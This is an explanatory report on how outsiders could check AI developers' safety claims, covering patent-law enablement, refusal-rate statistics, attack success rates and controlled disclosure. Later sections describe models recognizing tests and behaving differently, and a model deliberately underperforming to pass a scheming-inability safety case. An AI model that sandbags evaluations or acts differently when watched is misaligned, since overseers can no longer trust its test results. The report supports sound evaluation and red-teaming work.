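OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Its system card stated that it had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model must find all the right answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. The easier version had apparently failed to detect an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

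SecureBio did not strictly repeat OpenAI's test, but its result shows that a little disclosure can help. Readers could work out why the two comparisons disagreed because OpenAI had named the version it used and SecureBio could get access to both models.

Google DeepMind has published more of its materials. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared seven developers' safety tests in July 2025. It listed as open source Google DeepMind's tests of whether a model can hack, evade oversight and reason about its own situation. Anyone can try these tasks on another model, but confirming the published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro also requires access to the version Google DeepMind tested.

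Outsiders also report many of the results on public safety benchmarks. In the database that Reuel and colleagues studied, developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmark results, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But an outsider's result doesn't necessarily check a developer's, because across the whole database, 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests had results from only one party. Repeat tests would be valuable, because when different organizations measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

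In November 2026, OpenAI published evaluation details for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. Online platforms had relied on a few such programs whose makers disclosed very little. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms can now use such a program more effectively and improve on it. But possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so few outsiders could legally repeat the evaluation.

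### Are developers disclosing less?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports a mean of 40 for that edition. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

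Part of the fall in the mean comes from changes to the Index. In 2025 the team added new indicators, made several old ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of which scored below the mean. Without those four, the mean would have been about 49. But seven of the nine companies that the team scored in both years also lost points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell too, from 74% to 30%.

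The Index covers much more than safety claims. A company could document its safety tests perfectly and still score badly because it keeps its training data secret. Since companies disclose least about training data and computing power, the scores may reflect whether outsiders could rebuild a model more than whether they could re-run its safety tests.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed. That could be true even as the Index falls, if developers are writing more about their tests and less about how they build their models. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of leading models still rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness and safety.

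### Why the figures can't be averaged

The researchers counted different things, so their results don't combine into a single figure for how much of the industry's evidence outsiders can check.

| Source | What it graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | 61 claims of several kinds | 21% directly verifiable |
| Mahule | 412 claims, including safety claims | 38.1% well supported (26.3% for safety) |
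| Reuel and colleagues | 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring method | 3.5% with all the basic settings |
| Reed and colleagues | Three system cards, on 23 criteria | 16 criteria at least partly met by some card |
| Stanford CRFM | 13 companies, on 100 indicators | Mean score of 41 |

Averaging 21% and 3.5% would be meaningless, because one is a share of claims and the other a share of test results. The two percentages also rest on different standards. A developer could report all of Reuel and colleagues' basic settings but make the result impossible to repeat by withholding the prompts, or could omit a setting and leave the result easy to repeat because it used the default.

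Chaudhury's and Mahule's audits also leave out developers that make no safety claims, so a developer's silence doesn't lower the audits' percentages. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for the DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI models it looked at.

Researchers could get a more useful figure by drawing safety claims at random from the leading developers' system cards and having several people grade each one on the same scale. They would then need to try repeating some of the tests, including those behind claims that had passed.

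## What would a safety claim have to include to pass?

A developer would have to state exactly what it claims, describe what it tested, and disclose enough for a skilled practitioner to re-run the test. Two existing documents supply most of the details. The Oxford proposal to NeurIPS covers claims and their limits, and STREAM, the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues used to grade system cards, covers tests. Patent law has a general rule for how much work can be left to an outsider, which both documents lack.

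### Listing the claims and their limits

Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to begin with an inventory of every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, authors would state its scope, name the materials a reader would need to evaluate it, say how openly they can share them, and describe what makes the result uncertain. In a system card, an inventory would make it harder for a developer to test something narrow and then make a broader claim in the summary.

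The scope statement has four parts:

- the system that the developer tested, such as an early version, the released version, or one trained to refuse less
- the test environment, such as an offline copy or the live product
- the components around the model, such as filters, monitoring and human reviewers
- the remaining uncertainty, such as scoring errors or the chance that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test

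A version of the model that rarely refuses is the right one for testing what the model knows about weapons, but its results are not evidence that the released model's refusals work.

The required materials depend on the claim. If a red team reports no uplift above a threshold, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the test protocol, the range of things tested, and the threshold with the reasons for choosing it. For a claim of low risk to infrastructure, they want the methods, the scoring criteria, and the raters' qualifications.

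They illustrate the inventory with an invented paper about a model, Frontier-7B. It claims that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private weapons prompts, that safety training raised its refusal rate on a public test from 71% to 94%, and that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents. Anyone can re-run the public test, so that claim stands as an ordinary result. Outsiders can't check the monitoring, so the paper may mention it as background but not use it to justify a release. The weapons claim passes with caveats, one being that the automated judge disagreed with human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the paper did not allow for this when comparing the model with the threshold.

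### Describing the test

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Some criteria are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones, which is probably why Reed and colleagues counted 23. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the stricter version.

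| Part of the report | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question |
| Test and scoring | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how grading worked and how well graders agreed |
| Model setup | Exact version, active safeguards, attempts to get around them, prompts, tools and resource limits |
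| Results | Average or highest scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores and the people's qualifications, or another baseline |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, and any notable disagreement about it |

The thresholds are especially useful if the developer sets them in advance, because readers then know what result would have counted against its conclusion. In a sample passage by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be weak evidence that the model can, and would call for more tests.

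STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get a perfect score for carefully describing a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to replicate a test from even a very detailed report if the model or the questions were private. An enablement rule would therefore need to cover access to the model and questions as well as the description of the test.

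STREAM also leaves out some details that matter for refusals. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary card that lists the languages a developer tested, because a model may support languages it was never tested in. They also want developers to name a team that answers challenges to published claims and to commit to response times. Their sample card for OLMo 2 lists a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, so a reader can't tell what the score measures.

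### Translating the Wands factors

A regulator could use the eight Wands factors that patent examiners use to decide whether a safety claim leaves outsiders too much to work out. No court, regulator or published proposal appears to have applied the factors this way, so the adaptation below is original.

| Wands factor | Question about a safety claim |
|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | How many versions, users, languages and methods of attack does the claim cover? |
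| Nature of the invention | Is the claim about a measured rate, an ability the model lacks, or a safeguard that resists attack? |
| State of the field | Is there an established test that outsiders already know how to run? |
| Ordinary skill | Who normally runs such tests, and what access and equipment do they have? |
| Predictability | Do results on the tested prompts and versions reliably predict results on others? |
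| Direction given | Did the developer supply the prompts, settings, scoring rules and model version? |
| Working examples | Did the developer publish real prompts with the model's answers and scores? |
| Amount of experimentation | How much would an outsider have to work out before running the test? |

Patent examiners must weigh the enablement factors together, but predictability would probably matter most for AI. The USPTO manual defines it as a skilled reader's ability to extrapolate from known results to the rest of the inventor's claim. A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, so a developer would usually need test results for each kind of variation its safety claim covers.

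Patent law also provides for inventions that words can't adequately describe. An inventor who uses a newly discovered microbe can't tell readers how to find the same strain in nature, so in *In re Argoudelis* (1970) a court accepted a sample in a public depository instead. Similarly, an outsider could not recreate the exact tested version of an AI model from a written description. The developer would have to keep that version available for testing for as long as it makes the claim, but would not have to give testers a copy.

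### "Refuses 99% of harmful requests"

Suppose a developer says its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests" because it refused 990 of 1,000 test prompts. The figure is correct for those prompts, but the claim is about harmful requests in general. Even if the developer drew the prompts at random from the requests it cares about, another random sample might have given a somewhat different result.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

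(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. If the developer repeated the whole sampling procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly near 100%. For example, after 1,000 refusals in 1,000 prompts, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that there is no uncertainty about the true rate.

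The developer's result supports "at least 98%" but not "at least 99%", because the true rate could easily be 98.5%. The model would have had to refuse at least 997 of the 1,000 prompts to support "at least 99%". A larger test wouldn't help if the observed rate stayed at exactly 99%, since the interval always extends below the observed rate.

A developer that claims "at least 99%" is promising a minimum, so it needs evidence only for the 99%. In patent law, by contrast, Medytox had to enable its entire range because its patent covered all of it.

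The interval also assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the developer wrote 100 requests in ten versions each, and the model either refused all ten versions of a request or answered all ten. The test would then contain only 100 independent results, and 99 refusals out of 100 give an interval of about 94.6% to 99.8%. Scoring errors add further doubt, because if an automated judge mistook ten harmful answers for refusals, the model actually refused only 98% of the prompts.

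The interval also applies only to the kinds of prompts that were tested. If all 1,000 were plain questions in English, the result doesn't cover other languages, long conversations or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Adding 10,000 more plain English questions would narrow the interval, but the result still wouldn't cover those other kinds of prompts.

A perfect score also leaves doubt about a model's true failure rate. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. A developer who sees that result can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at that confidence level after a run with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. Ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000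 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

An imaginary developer could rewrite its refusal claim like this:

> On November 2–4, 2026, ExampleModel 4.1 (build 1028) refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests (99.0%; 95% Wilson interval 98.2% to 99.5%). We drew the requests at random from a set of 12,000 separately written English prompts and sent each one once, as a single message without a jailbreak. We used the public service with its standard safeguards, no system prompt and a temperature of 1. Two trained raters counted an answer as a refusal if it gave no usable help with the harmful task, and a third settled disagreements. The result does not cover other languages, longer conversations, jailbreaks or later versions. We have published the prompts, scoring guide and answers, and build 1028 remains available for testing.

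This would be too long for an advertisement, so the developer could shorten it to "refused 99% of 1,000 plain English test prompts" and link to the full version, as long as the short version isn't broader.

### "No one can extract dangerous help"

This claim covers every attacker and every method, so one successful attack would disprove it and no number of failed attacks could prove it. The developer would need a reason to expect every attack to fail, such as strong evidence that the model never learned the dangerous information. A list of examples would not be enough, just as it was not enough for Amgen.

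Developers sometimes describe their evidence in hours of effort. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection carried out 1,000 hours of red-teaming with one outside firm and 500 with another, covering weapons, cyberattacks and child safety. These figures measure the time spent testing, not what the testers found. Reflection also used failures from earlier rounds to train the model, so some of the hours were spent on versions it later changed.

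The same document includes a finding with clearer limits from an outside evaluator, Irregular. Beam's average success rates on individual hacking tasks ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, but the model completed none of the scenarios that required a whole operation. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially alter the cyber threat landscape.

To narrow the claim about dangerous help, the developer should first specify which attackers it covers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends describing in more detail the attackers an evaluation is meant to represent, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses standard attacker profiles with fixed resources. One of STREAM's sample passages describes a small group with about $15,000 and no science degrees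 above undergraduate level.

The developer also has to define dangerous help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises typically end once a model produces harmful content, without testing whether anyone could use it. Red teams also rarely measure what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search. A developer claiming that its model gives no uplift needs a comparison group working without the model.

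Suppose 20 biology graduates each spend 40 hours trying to get the model to answer ten questions about producing a dangerous pathogen, and none succeeds. The developer could advertise 800 hours of testing. But if the question is how many such people would succeed, it has only 20 independent trials, and the true share could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The evidence could support this claim:

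> In October 2026, 20 biology graduates without weapons training each spent 40 hours trying to get ExampleModel 4.1, with its standard safeguards on, to answer ten questions about producing a dangerous pathogen. None obtained an answer that two independent experts judged complete and usable. Up to 14% of similar people might still succeed. The test did not cover experienced attackers, longer efforts or later versions.

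The developer might not want to publish the 14% figure, but its original claim would have rested on the same 20 people. To bring that figure down to 1%, it would need about 300 participants, and all of them would have to fail.

### Who should be able to repeat the test

For a refusal test, the skilled practitioner could be a researcher who regularly evaluates AI models. A hospital may rely on the claim, but it doesn't need to be able to run the test if independent researchers can.

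A test involving biological weapons might require more than one person's skills. Under the USPTO manual, a specification for an invention that combines several fields is sufficient if it enables specialists in each field to carry out their part. In one case, the patent office's board allowed the hypothetical skilled practitioner to be a computer specialist working with a fuel injection specialist. For a claim about biological weapons, the practitioner could likewise be a team of an AI evaluator and a virologist.

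Patent examiners are wary of experts who have had private help. In *In re Brown*, a programmer said he had written the necessary program after meeting the inventor several times. The court was not satisfied that the application alone had taught him how, because the inventor might have told him more. Similarly, if a developer's engineers help an outside evaluator repeat a test, the evaluator may confirm the result without showing that the published description alone is enough to repeat the test.

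### How much work is too much

Courts have set no fixed limit on the time or money a reader may have to spend. In *United States v. Telectronics* (1988), studies that would cost about $50,000 (well over $100,000 in today's money) and take 6 to 12 months did not, on their own, amount to undue experimentation. The patent described one working version and a method for finding the right dose, so readers knew what to do.

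Courts have been less generous when readers had to write missing software. One court accepted the omission of a program that a skilled programmer could write in four hours. In the 1983 machine-tool case, the owner kept an essential program secret, and writing a replacement would have taken one to two person-years. The court called that "a clearly unreasonable requirement".

It makes sense to separate the expense of repeating a safety test from the extra work caused by missing information. If a developer spends $1 million on a trial with hundreds of participants, a faithful repeat will also cost about $1 million, however well the developer describes it. Rejecting the claim because of that expense would encourage developers to run small, cheap tests. Repeating a test takes undue work when outsiders have to guess the system prompt, rebuild private testing software or try one setting after another.

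A regulator might start by allowing two weeks of a competent evaluator's time to set up a standard benchmark from the published description, not counting the cost of running it. That number doesn't come from any court decision, and the regulator would have to adjust it after seeing how long real attempts take. The regulator might also need to pay for some expensive repeats, since a disclosure gives the public little protection if only the developer's richest competitors can afford to use it.

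### Could AI agents do the work?

If AI agents can reproduce experiments cheaply, a skilled practitioner can reasonably do more with an agent than without one. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 100 machine learning papers at NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one result, defined success in advance, and set a computing time limit. Four agents then each tried once to reproduce the result, using the paper and whatever its authors had released.

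| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code but no trained model | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Of these tasks, running released code is most like re-running a safety test, and implementing a method from its paper is most like rebuilding a safeguard. The agents' attempts cost only $12.21 each on average, but just 73 of the 400 succeeded, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, which suggests that they rarely failed for lack of computing power. The most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

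The best agents available would probably do better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and they note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents run code already known to work. They also excluded papers that needed paid or closed services, the kind through which outsiders reach most leading AI models. Sending 1,000 prompts to such a service is much simpler than training a model, so an agent might find a well-documented refusal test easier to reproduce than most of these papers.

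An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against a claim. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't separate agents' errors from differences in hardware or random variation. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. They fully reproduced 266, but teams reached conflicting results on 242, and reviewers later disproved some of the supposed refutations. A regulator should have a person look into a failed reproduction before rejecting the developer's claim.

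Better agents could change what developers need to disclose. Inventors can explain less as their readers' knowledge grows, and developers could similarly leave out routine programming details once an agent can fill them in within an hour.

But an agent can't work out which 1,000 prompts the developer used or which version of the model it tested. It could try combinations until one produced a 99% refusal rate, but many combinations might do that, so a match wouldn't confirm the developer's result. Cheap agents therefore strengthen the case for requiring developers to supply the prompts, scoring rules and model version, because outsiders could then afford to repeat a refusal test every time the developer updates its model.

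## If a test result can be repeated, is the safety claim true?

A safety claim can be false even if the test result behind it can be repeated. An outsider who repeats a test and gets the developer's result has confirmed the result, but the test may not measure what the claim is about. Measurement validity is the extent to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. An enablement rule doesn't guarantee validity, because a developer can fully disclose an invalid test.

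*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a hypothetical developer who defines an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could repeat the test and count the same number of unsafe answers, but the number would have nothing to do with safety.

A more realistic test might count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I can't help with that". A model that says this and then gives the dangerous instructions would pass, even when an outsider repeated the test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) re-scored models' answers using a keyword rule like this one instead of an AI judge. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

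### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often can't support such comparisons because the rates being compared measure different things.

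Their main example is a study that compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2. The study's new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. But the researchers generated only one final answer per request with the older method. With the new one, they generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a program picked the answer most likely to count as a success. So the 89% is roughly the share of requests on which the new method succeeded at least once in 392 tries, while the 31% is the share on which the older method succeeded in a single try.

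If a request has probability p of working on one try, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of working at least once in k independent tries. With p = 0.01 and k = 392, this is 98%. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would therefore almost always count as a success for the new method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

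They also tried 160 requests from another study on a version of Llama 2, without any attack. That study had reported a 31% success rate with one try per request. With 50 tries and more randomness in the answers, the rate was 83%, close to the 88% the study had reported for the best of its 17 attacks (though the two teams used different judges). An outsider who repeated the original experiments exactly could get the same numbers and still be wrong to conclude from them that the sophisticated attacks were much better than asking again.

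Some of the "harmful" requests weren't harmful either. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study had treated success rates above 80% in another category, political activities, as a striking failure of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, with seven borderline and two fine.

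Errors by the AI judge can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. For the second, it flags 76% and 16%, respectively, so the measured rate is 46%. Repeating the test with the same judge would reproduce the 14-point gap.

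### Safety or general capability?

A safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, closely track general capability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes their worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge generally did, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Some pairs of refusal benchmarks and some pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related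 to capability rankings than to other rankings with the same label, although some of those relationships were negative.

The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a repeatable result can support a false claim. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias benchmark for their commercial models, so a developer could improve a model's reasoning and appear to have reduced its bias.

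Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several things that don't rise and fall together. They also didn't separate the influence of general ability. Tests of over-refusal, which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, did well in their analysis because they clearly measured something different from capability.

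In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results of 81 AI models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, the source of the 94% refusal rate in the earlier example of a safety claim. A statistical model with three underlying traits predicted the results better than a model with only one, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. The three traits were one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

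A HarmBench score combines results for several kinds of behavior. A model that refuses 94% of the 398 prompts fails on about 24. If all of those failures were among the 56 prompts about chemical or biological harm, the model would be answering 43% of that group. An outsider could repeat the test and get exactly 94% without noticing that the failures were concentrated there.

### From the laboratory to real use

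Even a test that measures the right thing may not predict what happens after release, when users send different prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared HarmBench and another set of harmful prompts, AdvBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly because most users aren't attackers, and Kaur acknowledges the benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

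How often people make a request matters too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, so the model answered an estimated 7 hateful requests per 100,000 queries, compared with about 1 for self-harm. Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed tested only for risks their designers had already identified.

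A developer can make its tests more realistic by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which testers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next answer and check that answer. The method is hardest to apply when the model uses tools, because testers may have to recreate the files or websites involved. Developers hold most of these conversations privately, so a more realistic test may be harder for outsiders to repeat.

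The system around the model can change as well. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of software that manage a model's work. Two of these changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, this software made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Because the effect varies so much between models, a regulator couldn't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every score.

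Some of the drop may come from a change in question format rather than worse behavior. The software often removed the multiple-choice options before passing on a question, and Gringras found that format alone can change scores by 5 to 20 points. Either way, the model's score on its own was a poor guide to the whole system's score.

Small changes to the model can also matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer. The warm models made errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories, at rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the unadjusted models, but their benchmark scores were similar.

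Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that this reduces trust in some assessments, though it is unclear how reliably future models could recognize a well-designed test.

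Repeating the test does little to solve this problem. A model that recognizes the developer's test will probably recognize an outsider's copy and behave the same way. Publishing the prompts could also make the test easier for later models to recognize, if the prompts end up in their training data.

The same difficulty arises with any trigger that is rare in tests and common in use, as *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues mathematically. If a model misbehaves only under a condition that occurs in 0.1% of test prompts and 20% of real ones, a test with 1,000 prompts will include about one prompt with that condition.

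### Claims that something is absent

One success that others can reproduce is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. If a search finds nothing, the ability may be absent, or the searchers may have missed it.

Kaur calculates how much a clean test result should change our minds. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at either a given rate or half that rate, and testers get no harmful answers from 520 independent prompts, the number in AdvBench. The result favors the lower rate, but how strongly depends on how common the harm is.

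| Higher rate | Lower rate | How many times likelier a clean result is at the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 |

A test that finds no harmful responses is good evidence about fairly common harms but almost worthless for rare ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful response either once in 100,000 prompts or half as often. Testers would need to run about 139,000 prompts without a harmful response to double the odds in favor of the lower rate.

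A search that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can help more than a longer search. Suppose a red team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. But if the team's method would also produce apparent successes against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a method can distinguish the two.

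To learn how often their search would catch a dangerous model, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. If a red team also fails to find the ability in the positive control, its failure to find it in a new model is very little evidence that the new model lacks it.

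### Does repetition expose bad tests?

Vishwarupe and colleagues, the Oxford group behind the NeurIPS proposal, have a good reply. They argue that reproducibility is the standard way to find and correct distorted measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues' work supports this. They had to run their own experiments because the earlier studies' logged data wasn't detailed enough, and they could spot harmless requests that had been classed as harmful because the other researchers had published them. Stewart and colleagues likewise needed each model's result on each prompt. A headline refusal rate alone would not have been enough for either group.

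However, these researchers found the problems by changing the number of tries, reading the prompts and looking for patterns within the scores, not just by repeating the tests. An exact repeat keeps the original flaws, so getting the same number again is no evidence that the test is valid. The reply therefore strongly supports disclosing test materials, but it gives little reason to trust a claim just because somebody has repeated its test.

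Reviewers can also find a flaw without repeating any tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) assesses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The reviewers concluded that the test results didn't justify this claim. One objection was that the argument was circular, because a model with these abilities might deliberately do badly on the tests, so the results could show that the abilities were absent only if one already assumed they were.

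### What a rule would need besides enablement

A rule should also require an explicit argument from the test to the conclusion. Stewart and colleagues use a scheme from measurement research that separates the data, the claim and the warrant, which is the reason to think the data support the claim. Suppose the data show that a model refused 990 of 1,000 prompts. The claim might be that malicious users will rarely get dangerous help. The warrant would have to explain why refusals on those prompts predict what malicious users will get.

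Wyeth's cancer patent failed because there was no similar link between experiments on cells in a dish and doses for patients. Another laboratory could have repeated the dish experiment perfectly without helping Wyeth's case.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats reproducibility as separate from internal validity (whether a test supports conclusions about what the testers studied) and external validity (whether those conclusions hold elsewhere). A developer's argument could cover all of this by answering five questions:

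- What does the test measure, and do its scores agree with other tests of the same thing?
- How often did the same test catch a model with the dangerous behavior or ability?
- How do the test prompts and testers differ from real prompts and users?
- Which settings and surrounding software does the conclusion cover, and why?
- How did the developer check whether the model recognized the test?

Some of this takes little work, because Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores. The designer of a new benchmark can run some of the same models on it and see which existing benchmarks it resembles. For other questions, the designer will have to answer "we don't know", which is useful for a buyer to know.

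A regulator would find it harder to judge whether a test result supports a safety claim than whether the test is repeatable. It can check repeatability by having someone repeat the test, but experts may reasonably disagree about whether 1,000 prompts represent real attacks. The regulator probably should not be allowed to reject every argument it finds unpersuasive. It could instead require developers to publish their argument that the result supports the claim, and narrow the claim to the test result alone if that argument is missing, circular or contradicted by the developer's own evidence.

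## How can a claim be checked when the evidence is secret or dangerous?

A developer that can't publish its evidence can show it to approved reviewers in confidence, an arrangement called controlled disclosure. Patent law has used a similar arrangement for microbes since the 1970s, and in 2026 two leading AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. If a developer can't share its evidence even in confidence, it can claim less.

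### The case against publishing

Suppose a developer uses 200 questions written by virologists to test whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. The answer key explains how to fix the steps where an amateur would probably fail. Publishing the key would let others re-run the test, but it would also give terrorists a troubleshooting guide. Transcripts of successful attacks on the model's safeguards are at least as risky, since they contain both the dangerous answers and the prompts that produced them.

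Even harmless questions lose some of their value once they are public, because they may end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on them can look safer than it is if it has learned to refuse the particular prompts in a refusal test, or more dangerous than it is if it has memorized the answers to a test of weapons knowledge.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Anyone who obtained a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run the model without paying to train it. Training methods are valuable to rivals too, and they stop being trade secrets once they are public. Some people would add that helping rivals build powerful models faster is a safety risk. Developers also retire old models, partly because running them ties up expensive computers, so readers may be unable to rerun published prompts on the model that was tested.

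The more dangerous a model is, the more outsiders need to check it and the less its developer can safely publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues call a related pattern the "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers expect more important claims to come with more disclosure, but when the claims are about the safety of leading models, the more important ones often come with less.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to withhold the evidence from everyone. The worry about trade secrets applies mostly to letting others rebuild the work, rather than re-run it.

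### Depositing what words can't describe

When an inventor deposits a microbe in place of a written description, one deposit at a recognized depositary counts in every member country of the Budapest Treaty of 1977. There are nearly 50 of these depositaries, mostly culture collections that already store microbes for scientists.

Under US rules, while a patent application is pending, only people the patent office considers entitled to a sample can get one. Once the office grants the patent, the inventor must permanently lift her restrictions on public access, though she can ask the depositary who received samples. The depositary must keep the microbe for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the most recent request for a sample. If the microbe dies, the patent owner must replace it, or the office will treat the patent as if the deposit had never been made.

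Europe gives the public access to samples earlier, when the patent office publishes the application, but until the patent is granted, the applicant can insist that samples go only to an independent expert. A competitor can then have the expert examine the microbe but cannot handle it directly. The Budapest Treaty also allows countries to restrict the import or export of deposited microbes that endanger health, the environment or national security.

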